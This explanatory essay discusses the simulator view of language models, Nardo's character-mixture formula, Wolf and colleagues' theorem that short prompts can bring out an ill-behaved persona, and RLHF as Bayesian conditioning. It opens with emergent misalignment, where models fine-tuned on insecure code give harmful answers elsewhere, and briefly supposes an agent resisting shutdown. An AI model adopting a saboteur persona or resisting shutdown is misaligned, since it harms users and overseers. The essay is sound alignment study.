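# The simulator view of fine-tuning as reweighting characters, and what it predicted

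## The simulator view of a pretrained language model

The simulator view describes a large language model after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to continue text. On this view, the network is a rule for continuing any text plausibly, and beliefs and aims belong to the characters in the text, such as a patient teacher or the villain of a thriller. The pseudonymous writer janus named the view in the September 2022 essay "Simulators". Other writers soon applied it to the later stages of training, which they described as changing how much weight each character has in the model's output.

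That extension bears on whether a finished model that is trained further only on code a saboteur would write, full of hidden security holes, will also behave like a saboteur elsewhere, such as when a user asks for medical advice. Experimenters have since tested this on real models. Another question is whether people who held the simulator view predicted this behavior before the experiments.

After further training on insecure code alone, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to prompts that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. It contradicted the usual expectation, described in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), that training on a narrow task changes how a model does that task and little else. The harm in the data seems to matter, since *Persona Features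 Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports no such effect from the corresponding good code and good advice. Whether the simulator view predicted any of this depends on exactly what it claims, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how these models are made.

### From predicting text to chat models

A language model works on tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the n tokens so far. To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

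In this first stage, called pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous collection of human writing. At every token they penalise it by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. Much of the simulator view rests on a property of this penalty. Imagine an opening sentence that 70 percent of its writers follow with a popular myth and 30 percent with the truth. A model that gives the myth probability q pays, on average, −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), and that sum is smallest at q = 0.7. Betting everything on the majority is costly: with natural logarithms, q = 0.99 costs about 1.39, against 0.61 for q = 0.7. Siding with the truth is costly too. The model does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the writing, myths included. (Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.)

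A base model has only been pretrained, and all it does is continue text. Given a question, it may well write nine more, as if the text were an exam sheet. Shanahan and colleagues describe how to get a conversation from it by putting a script before the user's words. The script describes a helpful AI and gives some sample dialogue, and the model then writes the AI's lines. A system built this way is liable to produce toxic or unsafe text, so companies train the model further.

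Such further training is called fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the prediction exercise, with the same penalty as in pretraining, on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Training on a saboteur's code, as in the opening question, is usually supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's own answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings, instead of training it to match a text. The helpful, polite character that a chat product presents is called the Assistant.

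### The rule and what it produces

Janus wrote before ChatGPT existed and had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in mind. Janus had spent long sessions generating text with it, some of which ran to hundreds of pages. Until then, people who worried about advanced AI had sorted hypothetical systems into a few types, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An agent pursues a goal, an oracle answers questions as truthfully as it can, a genie carries out commands, and a tool does the particular job it was built for. GPT-3 could pass for any of these with the right prompt, but janus argued that none of them describes what GPT-3 is.

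The simulator view draws an analogy with physics. The same laws of physics govern a student who fails an exam and another who passes, so we attribute the failure to the student rather than to the laws. In janus's terms, the laws correspond to the simulator and the students to "simulacra", the things the simulator produces. A simulacrum can be a person, a thunderstorm or a furnished room. Simulacra that speak and write can more plainly be called "characters".

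Distinguishing the network from the characters it simulates explains some puzzling behaviour. Characters vanish when the scene changes. Two characters with opposite aims can share a page, and the network continues both without favouring either. A wrong answer shows only that the character evoked by that prompt got it wrong. Janus relays the case of a user who told the model to simulate a super-smart version of itself and immediately got the correct answer. The comparison with physics has a weakness, which janus admitted and left for a later post. A student's knowledge is in the student, but we can't say so simply that a character's knowledge is in the character, presumably because a trained network stores a great many facts about France, while the law of gravity stores none.

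On the simulator view, a pretrained network is not an agent with the single goal of predicting text or playing roles well, though Janus took that idea seriously because experienced users of GPT-3 talked that way. An agent with such a goal should steer conversations toward text that is easier to predict, and it should resist being switched off, since a switched-off model predicts nothing. Pretraining does not encourage either behavior. The network never acts on its own output during training. The procedure scores each prediction against text that someone else wrote, and the prediction does not change the text that follows. The training text does not supply a common goal either, because the people who wrote it wanted incompatible things, and many tokens, such as the year in a date stamp, serve no one's goals.

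This argument concerns what training rewards, so it does not establish what a given network has learned. A network could in principle learn a different objective that also produces good predictions. Janus therefore claimed only that GPT is a simulator insofar as training has instilled the intended objective.

The case against "oracle" is shorter and, to my eye as to most readers' eyes by now, hard to dispute.

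Pretraining rewards the likely continuation, and a question on an ill-informed forum is likely to be followed by an ill-informed answer. The term "tool" doesn't fit because nobody optimised the network for any one job, though it can do many. janus gives InstructGPT and Codex, two fine-tuned descendants of GPT-3, as examples of the genie, and remarks that following instructions is one usable subset of all the patterns in human writing. The essay says little else about fine-tuned models.

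Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is the claim that bears most directly on saboteurs. The thesis is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aims and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. It is derived from an older thesis in AI safety, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and from the premise that agents are in principle predictable. If a malicious programmer can exist and an observer can predict what that programmer types, then a good enough predictor can type it too, without being malicious itself. A more capable model can also simulate an incompetent character, and does so more convincingly.

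*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) takes "simulate" very literally. Its "simulator hypothesis" holds that a text predictor, if training optimises it strongly enough, will simulate the causal processes that produced the text, including human thought. A good counterexample to this as a general account of how the network works comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote it started with the primes and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and would have to factor it, which is far harder than multiplying, and imitating the writer's steps wouldn't help.

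Janus's essay holds up against this on a weaker reading, which is also the better one. On that reading, the essay is about the text. Each new token changes the state of the page, and the network is the rule for those changes, whatever happens inside it. Janus later called the essay's content mostly obvious and uncontroversial, and thought that readers who found controversial claims in it had generally misread it. The weaker reading still gives a rule of thumb for base models, which is that the model will continue a text the way the sort of author who most probably wrote it would. This rule fails for the primes but is a decent first approximation elsewhere.

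### What the essay leaves open

All of this concerns base models. Near the end of the essay, janus lists questions for later posts, including how a simulator's behaviour should diverge from the simulation objective once developers modify it with RLHF or similar methods. The essay doesn't answer this question, and it never describes fine-tuning as a shift of weight between characters. Janus warned at the start that the later posts might not appear, and in a comment made well afterwards still listed the effect of other training methods as work left to do.

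Two other questions on janus's lists are more relevant to the saboteur than the one about RLHF. Janus asks whether a simulator is equivalent to a goal-seeking agent when a single reward-maximising agent produced all the training text. Janus also asks what happens when the training data cover only some of the possible situations, since many different rules may then fit the data equally well but give different results everywhere else. A dataset of sabotaged code has this problem, because "write as a saboteur would, whatever the subject" and "put holes in code and otherwise carry on as before" both fit it. The essay describes the problem in general terms but offers no way to determine which rule a network would learn.

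### Authors, roles and the Assistant

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model predicting text sometimes infers the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it, and that these inferences then shape what the model writes. This claim is related to janus's but narrower and easier to test. Andreas demonstrates it with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31 percent were consistent with the first type of author, 33 percent with the second, and 36 percent only with the type that believes everything. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent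 accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89 percent of the output was that type's statements.

Unlike janus's essay, Andreas's paper has evidence about the inside of a network, though a tiny network. Andreas also reviews an experiment in which Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked full-sized models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, the model answered about 38 percent truthfully. A prompt that introduced the answers as the careful work of a "Professor Smith" raised this to 58 percent, and one full of conspiracy theories pushed it below 20. Neither prompt contained anything about the test questions, so unrelated falsehoods had made the model less truthful in general, which looks much like emergent misalignment within a single prompt. But a prompt leaves the network itself unchanged, and Andreas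 does not treat fine-tuning as a change in the mix of authors.

Shanahan and colleagues combine janus's vocabulary with the idea of role play. Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person who has thought of an object is committed to it, but a chat model only has to stay consistent with its earlier answers. If the user regenerates the final reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits those answers just as well. They argue that roles work the same way. At any point the model holds a range of characters who fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows that range. On this view, a user who coaxes threats out of a chatbot has not uncovered its real nature, because a base model has no authentic voice underneath the roles. They take no position on whether the network represents the characters explicitly.

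Shanahan and colleagues write that the effect of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on this picture is "unclear", and that the distinction between simulator and character "may start to break down". They still find it useful to describe fine-tuned models in terms of role play. Their paper, published in *Nature* in November 2023, gave the view an academic standing it had lacked. But janus has described the paper as a restatement of the essay's ideas, so it hardly counts as independent support.

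In January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the blogger Scott Alexander was less cautious than janus and said explicitly that fine-tuning selects among characters the model could already play. He had at first thought that RLHF turned a simulator into something else, a proper oracle or genie, but he now believed that GPT can only simulate. If trainers punish it for simulating bad characters, he argued, it will start simulating good ones, until it only ever plays the helpful, harmless and honest Assistant. If the raters had rewarded it for claiming to be Darth Vader, it would claim that just as readily. Alexander credited the idea to another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, and offered neither a derivation nor an experiment. He was also guessing at how OpenAI had instructed its raters.

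Bereska and Gavves, who accept the simulator view of base models more fully than anyone else here, disagree with him about this. They think RLHF creates an agent on top of GPT, with its own goals that may or may not match what people want. The disagreement matters for fine-tuning on the saboteur's code, even though that training uses no human ratings. If fine-tuning picks out a character, the model's behavior outside programming should be predictable from how human writing portrays saboteurs, but those portrayals are a much poorer guide if fine-tuning builds a new agent.

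## What it means to hold a distribution over characters

Fine-tuning can pick out a character only if the model already has a set of characters, each with some share in what it writes. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (March 2023) gives a formula for that share in a short "quasi-formal statement" that Nardo told readers they could skip. The rest of the essay mostly argues that training a chatbot toward one trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out.

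### A weighted sum of predictions

The statement begins with text-producing processes, which are anything in the world that puts text online, such as a chess game between Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Nardo says the model simulates every process that contributed to the internet, along with others that never took place, such as Carlsen playing Queen Elizabeth II. Characters are the figures inside a process, so each of these games has two. When one person writes the whole text, the process and the character are effectively the same, and the same formula applies to both.

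Let x stand for the text so far, y for a possible next token and c for a character. The model's prediction is then

P(y | x) = Σ π(c | x) · P(y | x, c), summed over all characters c.

Here P(y | x, c) is the probability that character c, having written x, goes on to y. The weight of c after the model has read x is π(c | x), where π is only a label and has nothing to do with circles. Before the model has read anything, c has the prior weight π(c), which depends on the training data, the architecture of the network and the training algorithm. Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into the weights that apply after x:

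π(c | x) = π(c) · P(x | c) / P(x).

The likelihood, P(x | c), is the probability that c would have produced the text x. P(x) is the sum of π(c) · P(x | c) over all characters, and dividing by it makes the weights add up to one. Nardo claims only that a real model updates in a "roughly-bayesian way". Nardo calls π(c) · P(x | c) the "amplitude" of c and the whole sum a "superposition", but these weights are ordinary probabilities, so they can't cancel each other out as amplitudes in physics can.

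For example, suppose that only two kinds of mechanic could be writing a garage's emails, an honest one with a prior weight of 0.9 and a crook with 0.1. The email so far tells a customer with a squeaking brake that she needs a whole new braking system. Honest mechanics write this in 1 percent of such emails and crooks in 25 percent. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the honest mechanic and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for the crook. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.034, gives new weights of 0.26 for the honest mechanic and 0.74 for the crook.

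The model now has to predict whether the email will go on to offer a discount for cash without a receipt. Suppose honest mechanics make this offer 2 percent of the time and crooks 50 percent, regardless of what they wrote about the brakes. With the prior weights, the probability is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068. With the new weights, it is 0.26 × 0.02 + 0.74 × 0.5, or about 0.37. The sentence about the brakes made the cash offer more than five times as likely, even though it didn't mention receipts.

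The same update is easier to follow in odds. The odds of the crook started at 1 to 9, and the sentence was 25 times as likely to come from a crook, so the odds moved to 25 to 9. Another sentence that favoured the crook as strongly would multiply them by 25 again. A character with a tiny prior can therefore gain most of the probability within a few lines, although one whose prior is exactly zero stays at zero whatever the text.

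A prompt works mostly by ruling characters out. Someone who wants a correct answer needs an opening that a person who answers badly would be unlikely to write, such as the one about Professor Smith. Nardo argues that too much praise should backfire. Introducing an assistant called Jane as having an IQ of 9,000 should make her answers worse, because such descriptions mostly occur in bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make mistakes when the plot requires them. Adding that the story about Jane is completely true doesn't help, because the update depends on who would write those words, whether or not they are true, and a fiction writer might write them too. Nardo derives this from the formula, and the essay reports no measurements of Jane's answers.

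In the formula, the weights shift with every token, and the model never selects a single character. Its texts still have exactly the same statistics as if someone had drawn one character at the start, using the prior weights, and let that character write everything. This is because multiplying the token probabilities together gives Σ π(c) · P(text | c). Nobody could tell from the texts alone whether a character had been drawn, just as transcripts of twenty questions can't show whether the player chose an object at the start.

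That equivalence holds only while the model can see the whole text. A network can process only a limited stretch at a time, 2,048 tokens in GPT-3's case, and text outside this window no longer counts as evidence. A commenter on Nardo's essay gave an example with two characters that start with equal weight. One always writes A, and the other writes A or B with equal probability. After ten A's in a row, the second character's weight is 1 in 1,025, and if the window holds only ten tokens, it can never fall lower. Nardo's follow-up, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023), makes the general point that a short window leaves more uncertainty about which character is writing.

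*Remarks* also warns against confusing an outsider's probability that the system will produce a given text with the probability, implied by the model's predictions, that a given process produced the text. The crook's 0.74 is the second kind. It might be far too high if the model's training data included too many crime novels.

### Traits that go together

In the garage, one sentence changed the prediction about another because crooks do both things. This tendency of traits to occur together is the feature of characters that matters most for the saboteur. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits with a number for each, and lists ChatGPT as polite +0.8, racist −0.7, deceitful −0.2 and so on. The figures are illustrations, not measurements. A list alone doesn't let us infer one trait from another, because that requires some combinations of traits to be more common than others. A character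 is therefore best defined as a bundle of traits that occur together in text more often than they would by chance.

The made-up figures below describe 1,000 mechanics who appear in a model's training text.

| | Lies to insurers | Does not lie to insurers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcharges | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Charges fairly | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Of all the mechanics, 9 percent lie to insurers, but 60 percent of those who overcharge do. A reader who learns only that a mechanic overcharges should therefore raise the probability that the mechanic also lies to insurers from 9 to 60 percent. The inference also works in the other direction, since 10 percent of all mechanics overcharge but 67 percent of those who lie to insurers do. If the traits were unrelated, only 9 of the 100 overchargers would lie to insurers, and learning that a mechanic overcharges would leave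 the probability at 9 percent.

These are frequencies in writing, which can differ a great deal from frequencies in life. Nardo quotes a complaint by Yudkowsky that clever characters in films are usually villains and have British accents. When predicting film scripts, a British accent is some evidence that a character is a villain. A language model trained on a mixture of scripts, court records and forum posts will learn whatever associations the mixture contains, including unfair ones.

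The table's four counts, however, are enough to predict fraud from overcharging without any reference to characters. Calling someone a crook adds the stronger claim that one hidden fact about the author accounts for many associations at once. Twenty yes-or-no traits have more than a million possible combinations, most of which will never have occurred. But if nearly all the mechanics in the text are close to one of two types, a single inflated bill shifts the predictions for all 20 traits, including those that have nothing to do with money.

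This claim may fail. Human writing could contain plenty of mechanics who cheat their customers and are kind to their apprentices, in which case cheating customers would not be bundled with unkindness to apprentices. Likewise, how much sabotaged code should change predictions of what the same author would say about medicine depends on how wide the bundles are. The formula does not determine their width, which depends on the training text and what the network has learned from it.

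### A well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part

In April 2023, a month after Nardo's essay, a group of researchers, most of them at the Hebrew University, used the same idea to prove theorems. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, credit the idea to Andreas and Nardo and simplify it drastically. They give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. Then they divide everything the model might write into two components:

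P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the prior weight of P₋. A split like this is always available because we can treat the training text as coming from many weighted sources, sort those sources into two groups, and add up the weights in each. Unless the two groups score the same, one will score worse than the model as a whole and the other better.

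The formula applies to whole texts. If the model instead mixed P₋ and P₊ in fixed proportions at every new sentence, nothing in the prompt could change the balance between them. Because the mixture is over whole texts, the weight of P₋ after a prompt x becomes

1 / (1 + ((1 − α)/α) · P₊(x)/P₋(x)).

This is Bayes' rule for two characters. With the garage's figures, α = 0.1 and P₊(x)/P₋(x) = 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, it again gives 0.74.

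The main theorem of Wolf and colleagues is that reducing the weight of bad behaviour does not protect a model unless the weight reaches zero. The theorem rests on assumptions about P₋. Its average score has to be at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It also has to remain distinguishable from P₊. However many sentences P₋ has already written, its next one must on average favour P₋ over P₊ by more than a fixed amount β, measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. (This average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) If α is above zero and these assumptions hold, then for any small number ε there is a prompt of

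(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the average score of the whole model is below γ + ε. Roughly speaking, the prior odds against P₋ are 1/α to 1, and each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in its favour by about e to the power β.

The required length grows only with log(1/α), so a very small α offers little safety. For models of the LLaMA family, Wolf and colleagues give possible values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With log(1/α) = 20, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4 sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller adds about 0.7 of a sentence. Under some further assumptions, an opening text that encourages good behaviour only raises the required length, roughly in proportion to the length of the opening text.

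The theorem's assumptions are more doubtful than its algebra. Few villains misbehave in every sentence and after every prompt, but P₋ must do so on average. A fixed α is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because the model must give any text, however long, at least α times the probability that P₋ gives it. If a model has a constant chance of returning to good behaviour after each bad sentence, the probability of an unbroken run of bad sentences eventually falls below any fixed α. The mixture then cannot contain a component that stays bad throughout. The theorem therefore applies to models that contain a lasting bad character, but it doesn't show whether a particular model contains one.

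Wolf and colleagues could not look for such a character directly, since they know of no natural way to extract the components of a real model. Instead they used a stand-in, a copy of the chat model Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to show the bad side of a behaviour. As the original chat model read more text in the bad style, its predictions approached those of the stand-in. The fitted value of log(1/α)/β was about three sentences, close to the point where the chat model's behaviour turned bad, as the theory predicts. But because the stand-in was fine-tuned, it may not resemble anything that was already in the chat model.

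They also ran the experiment on the base model, where β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct. A change in α alone couldn't make it more distinct, but P₊ is itself a blend of many characters, and changing the weights within that blend might.

### More than one way to divide the same text

Wolf and colleagues present their split as one possible way to represent a model's personas. Nardo was blunter in the comments under the essay, writing in a summary of a forthcoming chapter that the division into characters is not unique, which makes the theory "either ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial".

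We can group the 1,000 mechanics either by what they charge or by what they tell insurers, and treat each group as a character.

| Division | Character | Weight | Overcharges | Lies to insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By price | Overcharger | 10% | 100% | 60% |
| By price | Fair charger | 90% | 0% | 3.3% |
| By honesty | Liar | 9% | 66.7% | 100% |
| By honesty | Truth-teller | 91% | 4.4% | 0% |

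Both divisions reproduce the original counts exactly. Ten percent times 60 percent gives the 60 mechanics in 1,000 who do both, and so does 9 percent times 66.7 percent. A single character called "mechanics in general" also fits the counts. At the other extreme, each possible text could have its own character who writes only that text. Every language model is a mixture of that kind, so describing a model that way explains nothing about it.

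The choice of division doesn't affect predictions conditioned on a prompt. Suppose the prompt describes an inflated bill. If we divide the characters by price, the overcharger's weight rises to 100 percent, and the overcharger lies to insurers 60 percent of the time. If we divide them by honesty, the liar's weight rises from 9 to 60 percent, and the liar always lies. Both divisions give a 60 percent chance that the author lies to insurers. They must agree because conditioning on a prompt uses only the probabilities of whole texts, which are the same under both divisions.

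The two descriptions give different results when something changes the weights directly but leaves the characters as they are, which is how later writers describe fine-tuning. If the overcharger's weight rises to one half, 50 percent of mechanics overcharge and about 32 percent lie to insurers. If the liar's weight rises to one half instead, about 36 percent overcharge and 50 percent lie. The effect of giving "the bad character" more weight therefore depends on which character is meant.

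A commenter on Nardo's essay rejected the idea of a stock of characters, arguing that nothing in the physical process of training corresponds to a set of separate characters. In the commenter's view, the network has a single structure of beliefs, which may include uncertainty about who is speaking. The two descriptions are equivalent as long as only the prompt varies, since a 74 percent belief that a crook is writing yields the same text as a crook with a weight of 0.74. They differ under fine-tuning, because training might revise the single structure in ways that no change in the characters' weights could match.

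Nardo compares the difficulty to the preferred basis problem in quantum mechanics. Physicists can write the same quantum state as a sum of other states in infinitely many ways, and they need a reason to favour the sum whose terms look like ordinary objects in definite places. *Remarks* looks for that reason in how a system changes over time. Most rules of change allow no simpler description at a higher level, but the rule for our universe happens to allow one, with particles, tigers and people in it. Nardo predicts that something similar holds for language models. A good division into characters would then be one in which the characters persist and interact in simple ways. Neither essay carries out this research programme.

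Defining a character as a bundle of many traits helps somewhat in deciding how to divide a distribution into characters. Suppose there are two characters, and the traits vary independently within each. With two yes-or-no traits, the table of trait combinations supplies three independent numbers, but describing the characters takes five (one weight, plus two trait frequencies for each character), so many divisions fit. With three traits, both totals are seven, and the solution is generally unique except for which character gets which name. Further traits can test whether that solution holds. Real traits are surely not independent within a character, so this won't settle the matter for a language model, but it does make wide bundles much less arbitrary than narrow ones.

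Another approach is to look inside the network. In Andreas's toy encyclopedia, a classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state, and researchers have since found directions that correspond to personas inside full-sized models. Wolf and colleagues report that LLaMA models' internal representations of text cluster by whether the text shows good or bad behaviour. If a network computes something like "crook" and uses it for both bills and insurance claims, that is a good reason to divide the mechanics that way. The reason would be stronger if fine-tuning changed how often that internal signal is active but not its effects. Testing this requires fine-tuning the model, because every division fits the base model's text equally well.

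Nardo told a commenter who wanted the mathematics grounded in a theory of the mechanism that readers should take the mathematical terms loosely. This looseness hardly matters when the formula describes prompting, but an account of fine-tuning needs more precise terms.

### Characters that change or have never existed

Half a year before Nardo's essay, janus considered a similar view in "Simulators" and found it too narrow. On that view, GPT models a distribution of agents and the prompt selects among them. One problem is that the prompt keeps growing, so each agent helps select the next. In janus's description, neither agent need have appeared in the training data.

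The formula can handle this by adding characters. Each character covers a whole text, so a crook who reforms in the third chapter has to be a separate entry from one who never does. Nardo faced the same problem when a reader pointed out that heroes in fiction sometimes pretend to be bad. Nardo replied that the mixture must also contain double agents, triple agents and so on, probably with little weight. No text can refute a list that can always be extended this way. But the longer the list gets, the less meaning "the weight of the crook" has, because dozens of entries are crooks on some pages and not on others.

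It may be more natural to let characters turn into one another with some probability at each step, as in a hidden Markov model. A crook's weight could then decline over several uneventful pages without any evidence of honesty, because crooks in stories sometimes reform. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues would not apply as it stands if every bad character could reform this way, because no component would remain bad after every prompt.

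Janus's other complaint was about novelty, since most prompts that produce coherent text never occur in the training data. A model that has learned how words combine into new meanings can continue a scene whose people and setting no author ever described. The original writers' abilities do not limit the model either. Janus cites the Decision Transformer, which learned from random sequences of actions but could produce behaviour as good as that of the best methods of its kind.

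Nardo's formula allows for invented processes, such as the Queen's chess game, so janus's complaint does not refute it. But if the list includes every character that language can describe, the difficulty moves to the prior, which must assign a weight even to characters that never occur in the training text. Counting occurrences gives zero for all of these, so the network has to estimate their weights from their parts, and the formula does not specify how. A programmer who plants security holes and is otherwise a patient and truthful assistant may be almost unknown in human writing, but the description is short and both halves are familiar. Whether sabotaged code mainly favours this character or an all-round villain depends on the prior weight of each and on how likely each is to write the code.

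## How fine-tuning came to be described as conditioning

Bayes' rule suits prompting because the network stays the same and only its input text changes. Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and the procedure doesn't look like weighing evidence. The argument for calling it conditioning began four months before "Simulators" with Korbak, Perez and Buckley's *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which derived the distribution RLHF would produce if training succeeded completely.

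### A reward as evidence

If a model is trained only to maximize reward, its average reward is highest when every text it writes is the best one. A perfectly trained model would therefore give all its probability to a single text, or to a few that tie for first place. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences exactly, and nobody would want a chatbot that can write only one text.

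Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which takes away reward as the model moves further from its starting distribution. Let P₀(x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to a whole text x, P(x) the probability after fine-tuning, and r(x) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

J(P) = Σ P(x) · r(x) − β · Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/P₀(x)), summed over all texts x.

The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the fine-tuned model from the pretrained one, which is zero when the two are identical. The penalty weight β sets how much reward must be gained to justify a given departure. (It has no connection with the β in the theorem of Wolf and colleagues.)

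The distribution that maximises J is

P*(x) = P₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward, which gives r(x) = β · log(P*(x)/P₀(x)) + β · log Z. If we put this expression into J, the terms containing P₀ cancel and leave

J(P) = β · log Z − β · Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/P*(x)).

β · log Z does not depend on P. The remaining sum is the divergence of P from P*, which is never negative and is zero only when P equals P*, so J is highest there.

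P* has the form of Bayes' rule, with P₀ as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) in the place of the likelihood. The mathematics was already known. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and describes the result as known from research that treats decision-making as inference.

For a small example, suppose a model can give only three replies to a customer who asks about squeaking brakes, and raters prefer caution.

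| Reply | Pretrained | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't drive until we've looked at it." | 10% | 2 | 34% | 66% | 100% |
| "Probably fine, but get it checked." | 30% | 1 | 38% | 27% | 0% |
| "Ignore it." | 60% | 0 | 28% | 7% | 0% |

With β = 1, the three products are 0.1 × e² = 0.739, 0.3 × e = 0.815 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Dividing each by their sum, 2.154, gives the percentages. As a check, the optimum scores 0.77 on J, while the pretrained model scores 0.5. A model that always gives the most cautious reply scores −0.30, because the penalty outweighs its higher reward.

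In an appendix, Korbak and colleagues describe a case where a reward is literally evidence. Let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r(x)) is then that probability, and P* is the distribution of the pretrained model's texts given that the text is inoffensive. Sampling from the pretrained model and discarding each text with the probability that it is offensive would produce the same distribution without any fine-tuning. Halving β squares the likelihood, as if two independent judges had both found the text inoffensive. With an arbitrary reward, such as the scores in the table, the formula still holds, but the reward doesn't correspond to a natural observation.

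### Conditions that no prompt can express

Adam Jermyn's 2022 post "Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning" treated prompting and fine-tuning as two ways of conditioning a model. A prompt conditions the model on particular tokens in known positions. People often want to condition on other properties, such as the text containing a valid chess game or human readers finding it cheerful, which a reward can express but a fixed string of tokens can't. Fine-tuning can also imitate any prompt, because a very large reward for having the right tokens in the right places makes P* put almost all its probability on texts that begin with that prompt.

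In principle, then, rewards can produce any change that doesn't require raising a text's probability from zero. In practice, the model has to generate a text before the trainer can reward it, so very rare texts are hard to reinforce. Jermyn's example is a text that opens with the prime factors of a large number. A trainer can check the factors easily, but the model is unlikely to produce them by chance. Jermyn expected fine-tuning to work best for conditions that are easy to check and not too rare to begin with.

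Jermyn also co-wrote a longer work with Hubinger and others, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which named the idea the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model after RLHF is well described as the pretrained predictor under some particular condition. They thought this plausible but uncertain, and worried that RLHF might instead produce some kind of agent, as Bereska and Gavves argued later that year.

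Hubinger and colleagues extended the description to supervised fine-tuning, which they saw as nearly continuous with pretraining and expected to be mostly safe. A fine-tuning dataset can provide much more evidence than a prompt because it doesn't have to fit in the context window. Suppose each example is 2 percent more probable under one character than under another. Ten such examples in a prompt multiply the odds in favor of the first character by only 1.22. A thousand multiply the odds by about 400 million, if the model treats them all as evidence about the same author.

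### From texts to characters

Korbak and colleagues reweight texts, and characters do not appear in their paper. Jermyn and his co-authors write about conditions on the world behind the text. To get a claim about characters, we have to replace P₀(x) with the weighted sum from the previous section, Σ π(c) · P(x | c). The optimum becomes

P*(x) = Σ [π(c) · Z_c / Z] · [P(x | c) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z_c], summed over all characters c,

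where Z_c is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the texts that character c writes. The left bracket is the character's new weight, which rises if the character's texts earn more than usual. The right bracket is the character's new way of writing. Reward training therefore does two things at once, and only one of them is reweighting.

The garage example shows how large each effect can be. Suppose the three replies come from a careful mechanic with weight 0.2, who gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and a careless one with weight 0.8, who gives them with probabilities 0.025, 0.25 and 0.725. Together they reproduce the pretrained column of the table. At the optimum for β = 1, the careful mechanic's weight has risen from 20 to 41 percent. If nothing else had changed, the probability of "Ignore it" would have fallen from 60 to 47 percent. It actually falls to 28 percent, because the careless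 mechanic now says "Ignore it" 46 percent of the time instead of 72.5. More than half of the drop comes from changes in the characters themselves. The theorem supports pure reweighting only when the reward depends only on who is writing the text.

The mathematics of the KL penalty also gives no reason to expect training on one subject to affect another. In a chat model the reward applies to answers, so the formula holds separately for each prompt. The ideal distribution over answers about brakes is the old distribution reweighted by exp(r(x)/β). If the reward never distinguishes between answers about medicine, the ideal model answers medical questions exactly as before, and if medical questions never come up in training, the objective does not determine those answers. Expecting an effect across subjects requires the further assumption that the network uses something like a single set of character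 weights for every subject. A fine-tuned network would then become careful about medicine because the easiest way to become careful about brakes was to give more weight to careful characters. Whether networks work this way is an empirical question.

### One author or many

Supervised fine-tuning uses a set of examples, x₁ to xₙ, and no reward. The claim that it reweights characters "in a Bayesian way" could mean either of two things, each with a different formula.

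On the one-author reading, a single hidden character wrote the whole dataset, and the model works out who it was. Each character's weight is multiplied by the likelihood of every example:

π′(c) = π(c) · P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c) · … · P(xₙ | c) / (the same product summed over all characters).

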